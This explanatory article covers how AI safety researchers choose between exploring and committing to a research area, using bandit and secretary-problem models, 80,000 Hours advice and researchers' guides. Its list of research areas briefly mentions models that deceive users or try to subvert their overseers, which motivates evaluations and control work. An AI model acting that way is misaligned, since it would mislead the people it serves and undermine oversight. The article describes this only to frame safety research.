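# Explore or commit: how individual AI safety researchers choose what to work on

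## What exploring and committing mean in a research career

People who enter AI safety research usually have to choose a line of work before they know how good they would be at it. Suppose a new graduate with a mathematics degree and some programming experience is offered a place on a project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model when it produces an answer. She could start next month, or she could decline and spend a year trying both evaluations, where researchers build tests of what models can do and tend to do, and alignment theory, where they work mostly with definitions and proofs. Interpretability is her best guess, but she has done only one course project in it and has never tried the other two.

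If she joins the project, she commits (writers on decisions also say "exploits" or "specialises"), putting her time into the area that looks best given what she already knows. If she takes the year, she explores, spending time on an area mainly to learn whether it would suit her better than her current best guess. Newcomers often hear that they should explore early and specialise later. Whether that is good advice for her depends on how likely she is to find something better, how much better it would be, how long the search takes and how many working years she has left to benefit.

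### The areas she is choosing between

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat technical AI safety research as work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful, and they leave policy research out. They sort it under four broad headings: assessing risks, developing safe systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research, has a narrower scope, since it leaves out misuse and societal resilience, but it divides the rest into dozens of separate agendas. A newcomer's choice falls somewhere between those two levels of detail. A research area, in the sense that matters here, is a line of work with its own questions and methods. The main ones are:

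- Interpretability: explaining in human terms, from a model's internal workings, why it behaves as it does.
- Evaluations: measuring whether a model has a dangerous capability, or a tendency such as deceiving its users.
- Control: getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.
- Alignment training and oversight: shaping a model's behaviour through feedback, data or written principles, and finding ways to supervise models stronger than their supervisors.
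- Robustness and safeguards: keeping a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar inputs, and blocking attempts to misuse it.
- Multi-agent safety: studying what happens when many AI systems interact.
- Alignment theory: building mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning that should still hold for future systems.

Daily work differs between these areas as much as the questions do. *AI safety technical research*, a career profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts most of the field on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, people program and run experiments on current models. At the theoretical end, many prove theorems or develop new mathematical frameworks. Being good at one is weak evidence of being good at the other. According to the same profile, researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will work, so whichever area a newcomer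 picks, she can expect to meet someone who thinks it useless. She is therefore unsure both how much an area matters and how well she would do in it, and a year of trying things out will teach her much more about the second.

### Slot machines and jobs

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with a different average payout that he doesn't know. Each pull may win him money, and it also gives him a little evidence about that machine. If he always plays the machine with the best record so far, he may get stuck on a mediocre one because a better one happened to lose on its first two pulls. But if he keeps sampling the whole row, he wastes pulls on machines he already has good reason to think are poor. Finding a better machine is worth more when he has more pulls left,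 so good strategies tend to sample widely at first and narrow down later.

Economists have applied the idea to working life. In Miller's model from *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984), as James summarises it in *Learning and Occupational Sorting*, workers do not know how productive they would be in different occupations and spend their early years finding out. Miller showed that young and inexperienced workers do best to move towards jobs with a certain kind of risk. The intuition is that someone who can leave a job that goes badly and stay in one that goes well has more to gain than to lose from the uncertainty. People also learn about themselves faster in some jobs than in others. In *Experimentation and job choice*, Antonovics and Golan built an index of how much various occupations reveal about a worker's skills, and the careers they traced in American survey data fit a trade-off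 between that information and wages.

Besides money, a pull gives the gambler information value, which is the expected gain from better later choices that a trial makes possible. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* breaks it into the chance of discovering a path better than the current best guess and how much better that path would be. A trial therefore has no information value if no result would change what the person does next. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a graduate who takes a consulting job while already fairly certain that consulting is not the right long-term path. The job may teach useful skills, but the graduate learns little from it about where to go afterwards.

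### Fit, capital and horizon

For a researcher, the unknown payout rate is largely personal fit, which is how well she would do in an area compared with others who might work in it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats it as a multiplier on the average value of an option. If a typical researcher's work is worth twice as much in interpretability as in evaluations, but the graduate would be typical at interpretability and twice as productive as her peers at evaluations, her work would be equally valuable in either area.

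Fit for a job is hard to judge from outside. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reports a 2022 reanalysis of a century of studies on how employers pick staff. The best method, a structured interview, correlated at 0.42 with later job performance, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation between people. Short samples of the actual work correlated at 0.33, and years of experience at only 0.07. Applicants have already selected themselves for rough suitability, which lowers these correlations, so a complete outsider might learn somewhat more from the tests than the figures suggest. Still, if employers who know the job predict performance poorly, a graduate who has never done it can hardly expect to judge her fit by reasoning alone, and that is the main argument for trying the work.

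The area that fits her best may not be the one a group would want her to take. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Personal fit* points out that comparative advantage becomes relevant once people can coordinate, with each person taking the work that makes the group's total output highest. Suppose she would produce 4 units of research in interpretability and 3 in evaluations, while a fellow graduate would produce 3 and 1, and their group needs one person in each area. Interpretability fits her better, but the pair would produce 6 units if she took evaluations and 5 if she took interpretability.

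Work also builds career capital, which 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines as the skills, connections, credentials and money that help someone achieve more later. Some of it is transferable, such as management skill or an achievement that anyone would find impressive. Specialist capital, such as contacts within a single field, is useful for fewer jobs, but the best of those often require it. A person who changes area keeps their transferable capital but loses much of their specialist capital. The switching cost is the output they lose as a result, through relearning, lost contacts and weaker early work.

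The horizon is the number of years in which a person's work can still make a difference. 80,000 Hours takes its name from a horizon of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. The horizon could be far shorter if AI soon matches or exceeds people at most work or takes over AI research itself. Estimates of when this will happen are called AI timelines. Qureshi reported in May 2026 that some leading AI researchers saw a 60% chance of AI systems beginning to automate AI research by the end of 2028.

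### A model of one trial

Simple algebra shows how these quantities trade off. Suppose the graduate would produce one unit of useful research a year in interpretability. Trying other work takes *c* years, during which she produces nothing. With probability *p*, she finds an area where she would produce *m* units a year, with *m* greater than 1, and moves there for good. Otherwise she returns to interpretability. Her horizon is *T* years.

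If she commits at once, she produces *T* units. If she tries first, she has *T* − *c* years left, and in each of them she can expect *m* units with probability *p* and one unit with probability 1 − *p*. That averages 1 + *p*(*m* − 1) a year, for a total of

(*T* − *c*)(1 + *p*(*m* − 1)).

Trying wins when this total exceeds *T*. Write *g* for *p*(*m* − 1), the expected gain in each year after the trial. The condition (*T* − *c*)(1 + *g*) > *T* rearranges to *Tg* > *c*(1 + *g*), and dividing by *g* gives the threshold:

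*T* > *c*(1 + 1/(*p*(*m* − 1))).

Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that either evaluations or theory would make her three times as productive, and the trial takes a full year. Then *p* = 0.2, *m* = 3 and *c* = 1, so *g* is 0.4 and the threshold is 3.5 years. If she has less than 3.5 years ahead of her, she should take the interpretability job. Over 40 years, she can expect 39 × 1.4 = 54.6 units if she tries and 40 if she commits. The information value of the trial is 39 × 0.4 = 15.6 units, and she loses one unit from the year without output.

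That average combines two very different outcomes. Four times in five she finds nothing better and finishes with 39 units, slightly fewer than if she had never looked. One time in five she finishes with 117. Someone who judges the decision by its most likely outcome will conclude that exploring is a mistake.

The table shows how the answer moves when the guesses change.

| Chance of a better area (*p*) | Yearly output there (*m*) | Length of trial in years (*c*) | Horizon above which trying wins, in years | Expected output over 40 years if she tries |
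|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 46.8 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 11 | 42.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 | 41 | 39.98 |

With 40 years left, a one-year trial is worthwhile if the expected gain is above one part in 39, or about 2.6% a year, so only quite pessimistic estimates would make it a bad idea. A horizon of only a few years leaves far less room for error. 80,000 Hours remarks that finding a path twice as good could in theory justify searching for up to half a career. The formula gives the same answer for *p* = 1 and *m* = 2, where the threshold is exactly 2*c*. But *p* = 1 means that the search is certain to succeed, which nobody choosing a research area can count on.

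### What the model leaves out

The algebra's results depend on its assumptions, several of which are plainly false. Evidence on how much those assumptions matter comes from researchers' descriptions of their own trials, a twelve-week training fellowship, two large studies of scientists' careers, and counts of what safety researchers work on.

A year of short projects will certainly produce skills and may produce a paper, so assuming zero output during the trial is too pessimistic. In *Stepping Stone Mobility* (1997), Jovanovic and Nyarko contrast two accounts of what people learn on the job. In the bandit account, experience reveals what a person is like. In their own "stepping stone" account, it raises the person's skill, and part of that skill carries over to the next occupation. *Occupational Choice, Human Capital and Learning*, by de Melo and Papageorgiou, combines both in one model,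 where skills partly transfer and what a worker learns about herself in one occupation also bears on her productivity in others.

The amount of skill that transfers matters more than one might expect, because researchers become more productive with experience. If the graduate's trial year builds general research skill, she has lost only a beginner's year of output when she returns to interpretability. If nothing carries over, she starts interpretability from scratch a year late and loses the last year of her horizon, when she would have been most productive.

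The model also assumes that she loses nothing by moving. She produces *m* units from her first day in the new area, and she can return to her old place if the trial fails. Real moves involve losses in both directions. A study of 25.8 million papers measured a "pivot penalty", the drop in a paper's impact as it moves further from its author's earlier work. A researcher ten years into a field has much more specialist capital to lose than a graduate with one course project behind her. A researcher who leaves may also be unable to return. 80,000 Hours gives academia as the usual example, since someone who leaves after a PhD will find it hard to re-enter.

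A trial can also mislead her. A poor supervisor or an unlucky question might lead her to give up an area that would have suited her. If the trial misses half of the areas in which she would have done three times as well, *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the threshold rises from 3.5 years to 6. The opposite mistake, which the model leaves out, is worse. One lucky result could draw her into an area where she will produce less than she would have in interpretability.

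Finally, the model includes only her, but in practice other people are making the same choice. If she turns down the interpretability place, someone else may fill it nearly as well, in which case the field loses less from her year of exploring than she does. What she learns about evaluations may also save a friend from having to try it. But the field portfolio, which is the way a field's researchers are spread across areas at a given time, can become concentrated in one area. If every newcomer starts from the same guess about which area has the highest *m*, they will all try that one. By the time the tenth newcomer arrives, the others may have taken the easier problems, and her *m* will be lower than the figure she used to decide.

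## 80,000 Hours' advice to explore early

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and shares its findings for free through articles, a podcast, a career guide and one-to-one advice. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and it currently ranks risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problem. More than 500,000 people get its newsletter, so a newcomer to AI safety has a good chance of encountering its version of the advice to explore early. That version is about choosing between careers, such as academia and government, and needs adjusting before researchers use it to choose between research areas such as interpretability and evaluations.

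### How the advice changed

In 2015, 80,000 Hours' advice was mostly about how to try options without giving up much. *How to explore in your career* advised readers to list their most promising options and look for a way to test all of them. Someone torn between academia, business and nonprofits could intern at a nonprofit while at university, spend two years in consulting, start a PhD and choose at the end of it. 80,000 Hours also recommended "little bets", such as a one-week trial, and using times when employers forgive an odd choice, including gap years, summer holidays and the year or two before graduate school. It called this last option the "graduate school reset", because someone who goes on to a PhD, a law degree or an MBA can then enter an ordinary profession with little penalty for what they did before.

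Three years later, a book applying computer science to everyday decisions had made Benjamin Todd, a co-founder and the chief executive at the time, wonder whether people should plan to try several things at all. Perhaps they should go straight for whichever path could plausibly turn out best, and switch if it disappointed them. He discussed this with his colleague Robert Wiblin and the book's co-author, Brian Christian, in *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Wiblin admitted that the organisation had never been sure whether people explore too much or too little. It was confident that they write down too few options, but much less confident about whether they do too many internships or too few.

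By the time of a later interview on its key ideas, 80,000 Hours had adopted Todd's alternative and was recommending that people generally take the "upside option". *Career exploration*, which 80,000 Hours first published in September 2021 and which sets out its current advice, usually recommends the upside option first and offers the older plan of trying several paths as the alternative. The career guide, which 80,000 Hours revised in 2025 and 2026 with short AI timelines in mind, tells readers to aim higher the longer their horizon is.

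### What a job contributes

80,000 Hours counts a job's contribution to a person's long-term impact as a sum:

immediate impact + career capital + information value.

The formula also includes personal satisfaction. It is meant to stop people from dismissing a job that went badly as a waste. Suppose the graduate spends a year on evaluations, publishes nothing of interest and finds that she dislikes the work. The year had almost no immediate impact, but she has learned to run experiments on large models, and she will not spend the next ten years in the wrong area.

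Adding the terms makes them look more independent than they are. If her year on evaluations uses up her savings and she has to take the first job she can get, she can't act on what she learned, so the information is worth little. A trial that builds career capital may therefore also raise the value of the information it provides.

A path is worth trying if it might be much better than the current best guess, the person is unsure whether it is, and she can find out fairly easily. In the model of one trial, these conditions correspond to a large *m*, a *p* well away from both 0 and 1, and a small *c*. A path can meet two of them and fail the third. For example, alignment theory might suit the graduate very well, and she may have no idea whether it would, but she will learn little from a one-year trial if theorists typically need several years to learn whether their ideas lead anywhere.

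### Aiming for the upside

A person following the upside strategy ranks the paths open to her by how much she would achieve in each if it went unusually well, for instance in the best 10% of outcomes. She tries the top path first and moves to the next if she isn't on course for that outcome. 80,000 Hours suggests that people at the very start of a career might rank by the best 5% of outcomes, relax this to the best 20% if nothing works out, and eventually rank by the most likely outcome.

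Suppose the graduate expects to produce 1 unit of research a year in interpretability, or 1.5 if things go very well. If she works on theory, she has a one in ten chance of producing 4 units a year and a nine in ten chance of producing about 0.44, which averages to 0.8. Her best guess therefore favors interpretability, while ranking by upside favors trying theory. If one year is enough to show her which kind of theorist she is, she can expect 0.8 units in that year and 1.3 in each year afterwards, since she stays in theory only if it is going well and otherwise produces 1 unit a year in interpretability. Over 40 years that gives 51.5 units, against 40 if she never tries theory. Trying theory raises her expected total if she has more than about 1.7 years to work, or more than five if she needs three years to find out. Ranking by upside ignores this delay, so it can favor a path that takes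 too long to test.

The strategy resembles "upper confidence bound" algorithms, which are among the simplest good methods for playing a row of slot machines. The gambler gives each machine a score,

average payout so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of pulls he has made on all the machines and *n* is the number he has made on this one. He then plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose machine A has paid out on 9 of its 15 pulls and machine B on 2 of 5. A has the better record, 0.6 against 0.4, but the second term adds 0.63 to A and 1.09 to B, so he plays B. If B goes on paying at the same rate, A overtakes it after about four more pulls. A machine can thus have a high score because it pays well or because the gambler knows little about it.

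Mathematicians judge such methods by "regret", the money a gambler misses out on by not playing the best machine from the start. With this algorithm, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of pulls, so the gambler's mistakes become steadily rarer. This guarantee describes a very long run of pulls, but Todd estimates that a 40-year career, at one to three years a job, contains ten or twenty.

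Christian named other assumptions of the slot machine puzzle that don't hold for careers. A gambler learns the result at once, can lose only the coin he put in, and can move freely to the next machine. Changing career has a switching cost, which someone who later returns to her old career incurs twice, and this is a reason to explore less. The machines in the puzzle also never change, whereas employers and whole fields do, so old information goes stale and it makes sense to keep exploring for longer. Some careers also become more rewarding with practice, and a violinist who judged by her first hundred attempts would give up.

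The gambler calculates his bound from payouts he has counted, but the graduate has to imagine hers. If she pictures success in theory more vividly than success in evaluations, she will rank theory higher for no good reason. She can limit the effect by writing down beforehand what "on course" would look like after six months, so that she does switch if the trial disappoints.

### Trying several paths in turn

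The alternative is to plan to try several paths and choose between them later. Doing this well depends mostly on the order in which you try them. 80,000 Hours describes a common pattern: a gap year, several internships during the degree, a year or two of something unusual after graduating, and then either more of the unusual thing or graduate school. Later on, a person who can't decide between two options should start with the one that is easier to leave. For example, they should try business before nonprofits, because moving from nonprofits to business is harder.

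People using either strategy only test options they have already thought of, so 80,000 Hours also suggests trying a "wildcard", something well outside their experience. Todd went to China to learn Chinese before university with no particular use in mind, and the language later helped him when he worked with an expert on the country. Similarly, search algorithms often include random moves, which can move a search away from an option that is only better than those near it.

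Trying several paths delays commitment by years, so 80,000 Hours prefers the upside strategy for people who can already name a promising path. Bandit theory gives another reason for caution. A gambler who samples machines for a fixed period and then plays one forever may have picked the wrong one, and would then win less on average on every later pull. Leaving room to reconsider avoids this. Trying several paths works best for people who are very unsure, are early in their careers and would not give up a position they could not regain. They might make exploring their top priority for 5–20% of a career, or 2–8 years.

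### Where the 2–8 years come from

That range comes from adjusting the answer to the "secretary problem". An employer wants to hire the single best of a known number of candidates, whom she interviews in random order. After each interview she must hire the candidate or reject them for good, knowing only how they compare with those she has already seen. Her best strategy is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all of them.

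The 37% comes from a calculation. Suppose the employer rejects the first fraction *x* of candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. If the best candidate comes at a later point *t*, she will still be looking only if the best of the earlier candidates was in the fraction she rejected, because otherwise she would already have hired someone. The chance of that is *x*/*t*. Adding this up for every *t* from *x* to 1 gives −*x* ln *x*, which is largest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 0.37. The chance of success is then also 1/*e*, so even the best possible rule fails 63% of the time.

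Spending 37% of a 40-year career on trials would take almost 15 years. 80,000 Hours considers this too long and explains in a footnote how the puzzle differs from a career.

| In the secretary problem | In a career | Effect on how much to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Looking costs nothing | Every trial takes time that could go into work | Less |
| Only the very best candidate counts as a success | A second-best path is still worth a lot | Less |
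| Nobody can return to a rejected candidate | People can often return to an earlier path | More |
| The employer does not become more productive while she looks | People produce more with experience, so early years cost less | More |
| A late success counts as much as an early one | Future impact may deserve a discount, which shortens the horizon | Less |
| The employer starts with no idea how good candidates will be | People already know a good deal about their options | Probably less |

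If a rejected candidate has a 50% chance of accepting a later offer, Christian said, the employer should look at 61% of the pool before committing, rather than 37%. 80,000 Hours thinks the reasons to explore less outweigh the reasons to explore more, but its footnote doesn't include a calculation that reduces 37% to 5–20%.

One correction, changing the goal to the best result on average, is easy to check. If the candidates' true values are spread evenly, the employer should reject the first two of ten candidates, or the first three or four of twenty. For a career of ten or twenty jobs, this lowers the 37% to 15–20%, the top of the range. A penalty for each trial would lower it further, while very unequal values or the option to go back would raise it. The range is therefore reasonable as a rough guess.

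The original rule sets aside a share of the options, but 80,000 Hours converts this into a share of a person's years. The graduate's list had seven research areas. For seven candidates, the original rule is to reject the first two and take the next one that beats both. Sampling two areas takes half a year if each trial lasts three months, but four years if each is a two-year job. The number of years depends mostly on how long it takes to learn something from one trial.

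Research areas differ from job candidates in other ways too. *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers*, a post on the blog of Washington University in St. Louis' mathematics department, points out that skills carry over between areas, that a researcher can pursue several programmes at once, and that researchers can return to mathematical problems later. The first two points also mean that AI safety researchers lose less by exploring. The third is less certain in AI safety, because another group may solve the problem first, or companies may release the systems it concerns before anyone has an answer.

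A person can also explore without fixing the number of years in advance. In *How much career exploration is enough?*, Bye recommends committing after several weeks without new information that changes one's estimates, provided no such information is on its way, and then reconsidering about once a year. This rule adapts to how fast someone is learning, but it could mislead a person whose estimates have settled only because she has stopped testing them.

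### Jess Whittlestone's path

80,000 Hours illustrates trying several paths with the story of a woman it calls Jess. She graduated in mathematics and philosophy in 2012, leaning towards research in philosophy of mind but worried that it would do little good. She spent several months in finance, worked in nonprofits, read about different research areas and spoke to many people. Those conversations led to an offer to do a psychology PhD on how policymakers could make better decisions. During the PhD, she interned at an evidence-based policy think tank and wrote about psychology for an online newspaper. At the end of the story, she could still go into academia, policy or writing.

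In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd described Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who was drawn to philosophy of mind but doubted its impact. She explored policy and nonprofits, then went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team. She is almost certainly the Jess in the article. The article gives no surname and Todd did not mention it, but the first name and many other details match. Whittlestone later moved into AI ethics and policy and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank working on extreme risks. *Time* magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

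Exploring clearly did her career no lasting harm. How much it helped is harder to judge, because 80,000 Hours chose a successful person as its example and nobody can know what she would have achieved by going straight into a PhD. Her months in finance also fit the organisation's own conditions poorly. She expected to dislike the work, and she did, so she learned little that could have changed her plans. The conversations took far less time and led directly to the PhD. The field she ended up in was not among the options in the earlier account, but she brought to it some useful knowledge of policy and of how people make decisions.

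### Transferable or specialist capital

Todd has said he is unsure how to balance transferable and specialist career capital, and in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) he listed this balance among the things 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong. If transferable capital matters more, 80,000 Hours should advise people to become very good at something generally useful, such as management, journalism or the civil service. It should instead advise them to bet on the problems that look most important now if specialist capital matters more, and to learn the skills those problems need, for instance by studying machine learning for AI safety.

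The answer depends on how likely today's priorities are to last and how much each kind of capital would be worth if they changed. Suppose that in twenty years, specialist training would let the graduate produce 3 units a year if the priorities hold but only 1 if they don't, while transferable skills would let her produce 2 either way. She should specialise if she thinks the priorities are more likely than not to hold. If her machine-learning expertise would still yield 1.5 units after a change, a chance of more than one in three is enough. Good fallback options therefore make a speciality much less risky than it first appears, which is one reason 80,000 Hours has been comfortable recommending specialised paths.

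Todd advises people who are unsure, or who need both kinds of career capital, to build transferable capital first, because they can still specialise afterwards. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay for people already involved in effective altruism, goes further and argues that most of them should spend at least their first few years building career capital, although social pressure pushes graduates towards jobs at the movement's own organisations. Its author concedes that many of the essay's claims are unsubstantiated. For effective altruism as a whole, however, Todd thought that 10,000 experts in a variety of fields would be more useful than 10,000 management consultants. The most valuable work often requires expertise that nobody will acquire if everyone keeps their options open.

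### Limits on the advice

80,000 Hours gives several caveats to its advice to explore early, including that it is hard to return to academia after leaving. Returning is easier in computer science and economics than in most subjects, which helps many AI safety researchers, and a break before the PhD does little harm.

Exploring also delays a person's impact, which is a serious drawback if the best opportunities are temporary. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone trying to shape a fast-moving technology, which will be harder to influence later.

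The case for aiming high also assumes that failure does little damage. For an individual, this means having savings and a fallback. Christian described a friend at Google whose manager admitted he would gladly rehire him if his startup failed, so the friend risked little more than time. Someone who borrows heavily for a law degree and then finds she hates law loses much more. In what 80,000 Hours calls "fragile fields", a bad attempt can also set back everyone else's work, so anyone trying something high-stakes there should first reduce the chance of doing harm, even if this makes the trial less ambitious.

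80,000 Hours also advises people who are unsure whether to quit to do so, partly because of a coin-flipping experiment by the economist Steven Levitt. It believes most people stay too long because they dwell on what they have already invested and fear the unknown. In a 1960s laboratory experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, however, people explored for too long. As Christian recalled it, they had 1,000 turns with a box that had two lights, one of which came on about 60% of the time and the other about 40%. On each turn they could watch which light came on or bet on one without seeing the result. The best plan was to watch 38 times and then bet on the more frequent light for the remaining 962 turns, but people watched 505 times on average.

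Wiblin thought the experiment revealed little about real life. The players could learn only by watching and earn only by betting, whereas someone in a job gets paid while learning about it. The players may also have suspected that the odds were changing. His objections are good, but they leave the original question open. Some people may well quit too late while others never settle.

### How much depends on the 100-fold spread

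80,000 Hours' boldest argument for exploring depends on some of the paths open to a person doing 10 or 100 times as much good as others. If they do, she could search for ten years, find a path that does 10 times as much good, and achieve in her remaining 30 years what would have taken 300 on her old path. The search can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. In a model with one trial and a 40-year horizon, a ten-year search for a ten-fold improvement is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 4%. For a doubling, the chance has to be better than one in three. For an improvement of less than a third, the search isn't worthwhile even if success is certain.

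80,000 Hours argues for the spread in *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, the conclusion of a series it stopped updating in 2023. The article combines three sources of variation: the problem a person works on, the opportunity a path gives her to contribute, and how well the work fits her. Some problems appear to be hundreds of times more neglected than others relative to their scale, and some paths seem to allow 100 times the contribution. Multiplying such differences soon gives a very large number, but it also multiplies the errors. The highest of many uncertain estimates is usually an overestimate. The factors may also offset each other, for example if a problem is neglected because progress on it is very hard.

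Even if the spread is real, a trial may be the wrong way to find the best path. One 80,000 Hours article is titled *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact*. A person can learn how neglected a problem is by reading about it and counting the people who work on it, while she mainly learns from a year in a job how well the work suits her. A 100-fold difference between problems is a strong reason to think carefully about problems before applying for anything, but a much weaker reason to try several jobs.

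Once someone has chosen AI safety, most of the variation between problems no longer affects her choice. Research areas within the field may still differ greatly in value, but the benefit she can hope for from a trial is finding work that fits her better.

According to 80,000 Hours, the top 10% of people in a field make about half of all contributions, so they average nine times as much as the other 90%. Those figures compare different people, but the graduate needs to know how much one person's output changes between areas. If the most productive people owe their success largely to programming skill, judgement and energy, they would do well in several areas, and someone with less of these would not gain nine-fold by moving. It is more reasonable to hope that moving will double or triple a person's output than multiply it by 10 or 100.

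The table applies the threshold formula to both ends of the 2–8 year range, assuming a one in five chance of finding something better.

| Improvement if the search succeeds (*m*) | Horizon needed for 2 years of exploring | Horizon needed for 8 years of exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 3.1 years | 12.4 years |
| 3 times | 7 years | 28 years |
| 2 times | 12 years | 48 years |

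Any useful work done during the trials would lower these figures. Still, eight years of searching makes sense if it might multiply a person's impact by ten, but if it might only double their impact, the required horizon is longer than a whole career. Newcomers choosing between research areas should look for much shorter trials. Three months of trials with the same one in five chance of doubling impact requires a horizon of only a year and a half.

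## Guides by AI safety researchers on choosing a first research area

Researchers who write guides for newcomers suggest trials lasting from a weekend to a few hundred hours. One of the most influential guides is Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), written with comments from about a dozen people, many of them safety researchers. 80,000 Hours based much of its 2023 review of technical safety research on this guide, so where the two agree, they count as little more than one opinion. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *AGI safety career advice* in 2023. All this advice rests on experience and judgement, not on data about how newcomers fared after following it.

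### Fit against importance

Rogers-Smith had no strong view on which kind of alignment work was most valuable. He thought most researchers saw good work to do in both empirical and theoretical research, so he told newcomers to choose between the two by personal fit and to work out along the way which specific projects matter. Ngo emphasized fit more strongly, and thought the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighed the other differences between most pairs of jobs in the field.

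*So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024), by a research lead at the small research organisation Timaeus, argues against looking for the single most important area. He had spent a long time looking for it and at first settled on governance, but he reasoned that good governance would mostly gain time. Evaluations and control could extend that time, and interpretability researchers could use it to make further advances, so each area depends on progress in the others. He concluded that, for a first job, fit matters far more than choosing the most important area.

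Suppose the graduate thinks a unit of research in alignment theory is worth twice as much as a unit in interpretability, but she would be only a third as productive at theory. A year of her work in theory is then worth about 0.67 (2 × 1/3) times as much as a year in interpretability, so she should choose interpretability. Theory is the better choice if *v* × *r* is more than 1, where *v* is its relative value and *r* is her relative productivity there. Fairly small errors in these estimates can reverse the result.

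| The true situation | *v* | *r* | *v* × *r* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimates are right | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Interpretability |
| Theory is four times as valuable | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | Theory |
| She would be 60% as productive at theory | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Theory |
| Both true figures are 25% higher than she thought | 2.5 | 0.42 | 1.04 | Theory |

A trial would improve her estimate of *r* but do little to improve her estimate of *v*, which is probably less accurate. Rogers-Smith himself wrote that even within interpretability or robustness, some directions are orders of magnitude more valuable than others.

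If the values differ that much, knowing them could be very useful. Suppose theory has a one in ten chance of being worth 20 times as much as interpretability and is otherwise worthless. On average it is still worth twice as much, so she should still choose interpretability. But if she could find out first which is true, she would choose theory one time in ten and produce 6.7 units a year there, raising her expected output from 1 unit a year to about 1.57. The argument for choosing by fit is strongest if newcomers can't learn much about which areas matter. She probably can't learn much quickly, since people who have studied the question for years still disagree.

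### Tests for each kind of work

The guides offer different tests for engineers, who mainly build and run experiments, for research leads, who choose the questions, and for theorists.

| Kind of work | Test | Time needed | Good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Reproduce a typical machine-learning paper | A few hundred hours | Finishing in that time |
| Engineering | Add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one | A few weeks | Being able to do it |
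| Leading empirical research | Do research under a good supervisor | Part of a degree, or 6–12 months full-time | One first-author workshop paper and a place among the authors of a major conference paper |
| Theory | Read about one topic, then try to say something new about it | About 50 hours for each half | Enjoying the work and finding it productive |
| Interpretability | Do a small project | A weekend | Wanting to do more |

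The first two tests came from employers. Google DeepMind said it would probably interview anyone who could pass the first and shared its interests, and a hiring manager at Anthropic proposed the second. Both show whether someone is ready for a job rather than whether they could become good at it, a distinction Rogers-Smith made about the Anthropic test. The graduate would probably fail both today and learn little from it. It would suit her better to follow Ngo's advice and start a concrete project that gives fast feedback, then watch how quickly she makes progress.

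AI has also made the first test harder to interpret. Neel Nanda, in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), reported that the newcomers he supervised had become strikingly better within six months. He credited much of this to better language models and called it a mistake not to use them for coding. If an AI system writes most of the code, reproducing a paper in 200 hours no longer shows that a person is a good engineer. But technical fellowships often set coding interviews that applicants must pass without AI, according to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a later guide by an engineer in New Zealand.

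Fit for theory is harder to test, and Rogers-Smith admitted he didn't really know how to test it. He suggested that newcomers ask whether they could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had spent their degree preparing for it. 80,000 Hours added four things that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hired theorists, looked for in 2023: creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having thought a lot about alignment. The graduate can judge most of these from her degree before she starts a trial.

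If the signs are good, a new researcher considering theory can test it with 50 hours of reading and 50 hours of work. 80,000 Hours kept the two halves but let each last from 10 to 100 hours. A hundred hours is a twentieth of a working year, so if the trial has a one in five chance of doubling her output, it is worthwhile if she has more than about four months of work ahead of her. But she would mainly learn whether she likes theory. Rogers-Smith warned people not to conclude much from having little to say at the end. Ngo also told junior researchers to treat conceptual research as useless until it leads to code or a theorem, and to expect to write the code or prove the theorem themselves. She would learn more if she spent the second 50 hours trying to prove something.

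The order in which a new researcher tests her options matters because some tests give her more useful skills and credentials than others. Rogers-Smith noted that research experience helps with applications for engineering jobs more than engineering experience helps with PhD applications, which depend on publications and references. He also considered theory much riskier than machine learning because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the alignment community. Someone with no strong preference should probably start with a small empirical research project.

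### When to stop

Most research projects fail, so one failure is weak evidence about fit. Suppose the graduate's small projects would succeed a third of the time in an area that suits her and a tenth of the time in one that doesn't. A single failure is only 1.35 times as likely in the unsuitable area as in the suitable one, but five failures in a row are about 4.5 times as likely. She therefore learns more about her fit from several small projects than from one long one.

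Nanda recommends a schedule that produces several results quickly. A newcomer spends at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. She then works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. If she learns nothing in two hours, she should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends she can pick another problem. The Timaeus researcher advises more patience, telling beginners to give each problem a real try before moving on.

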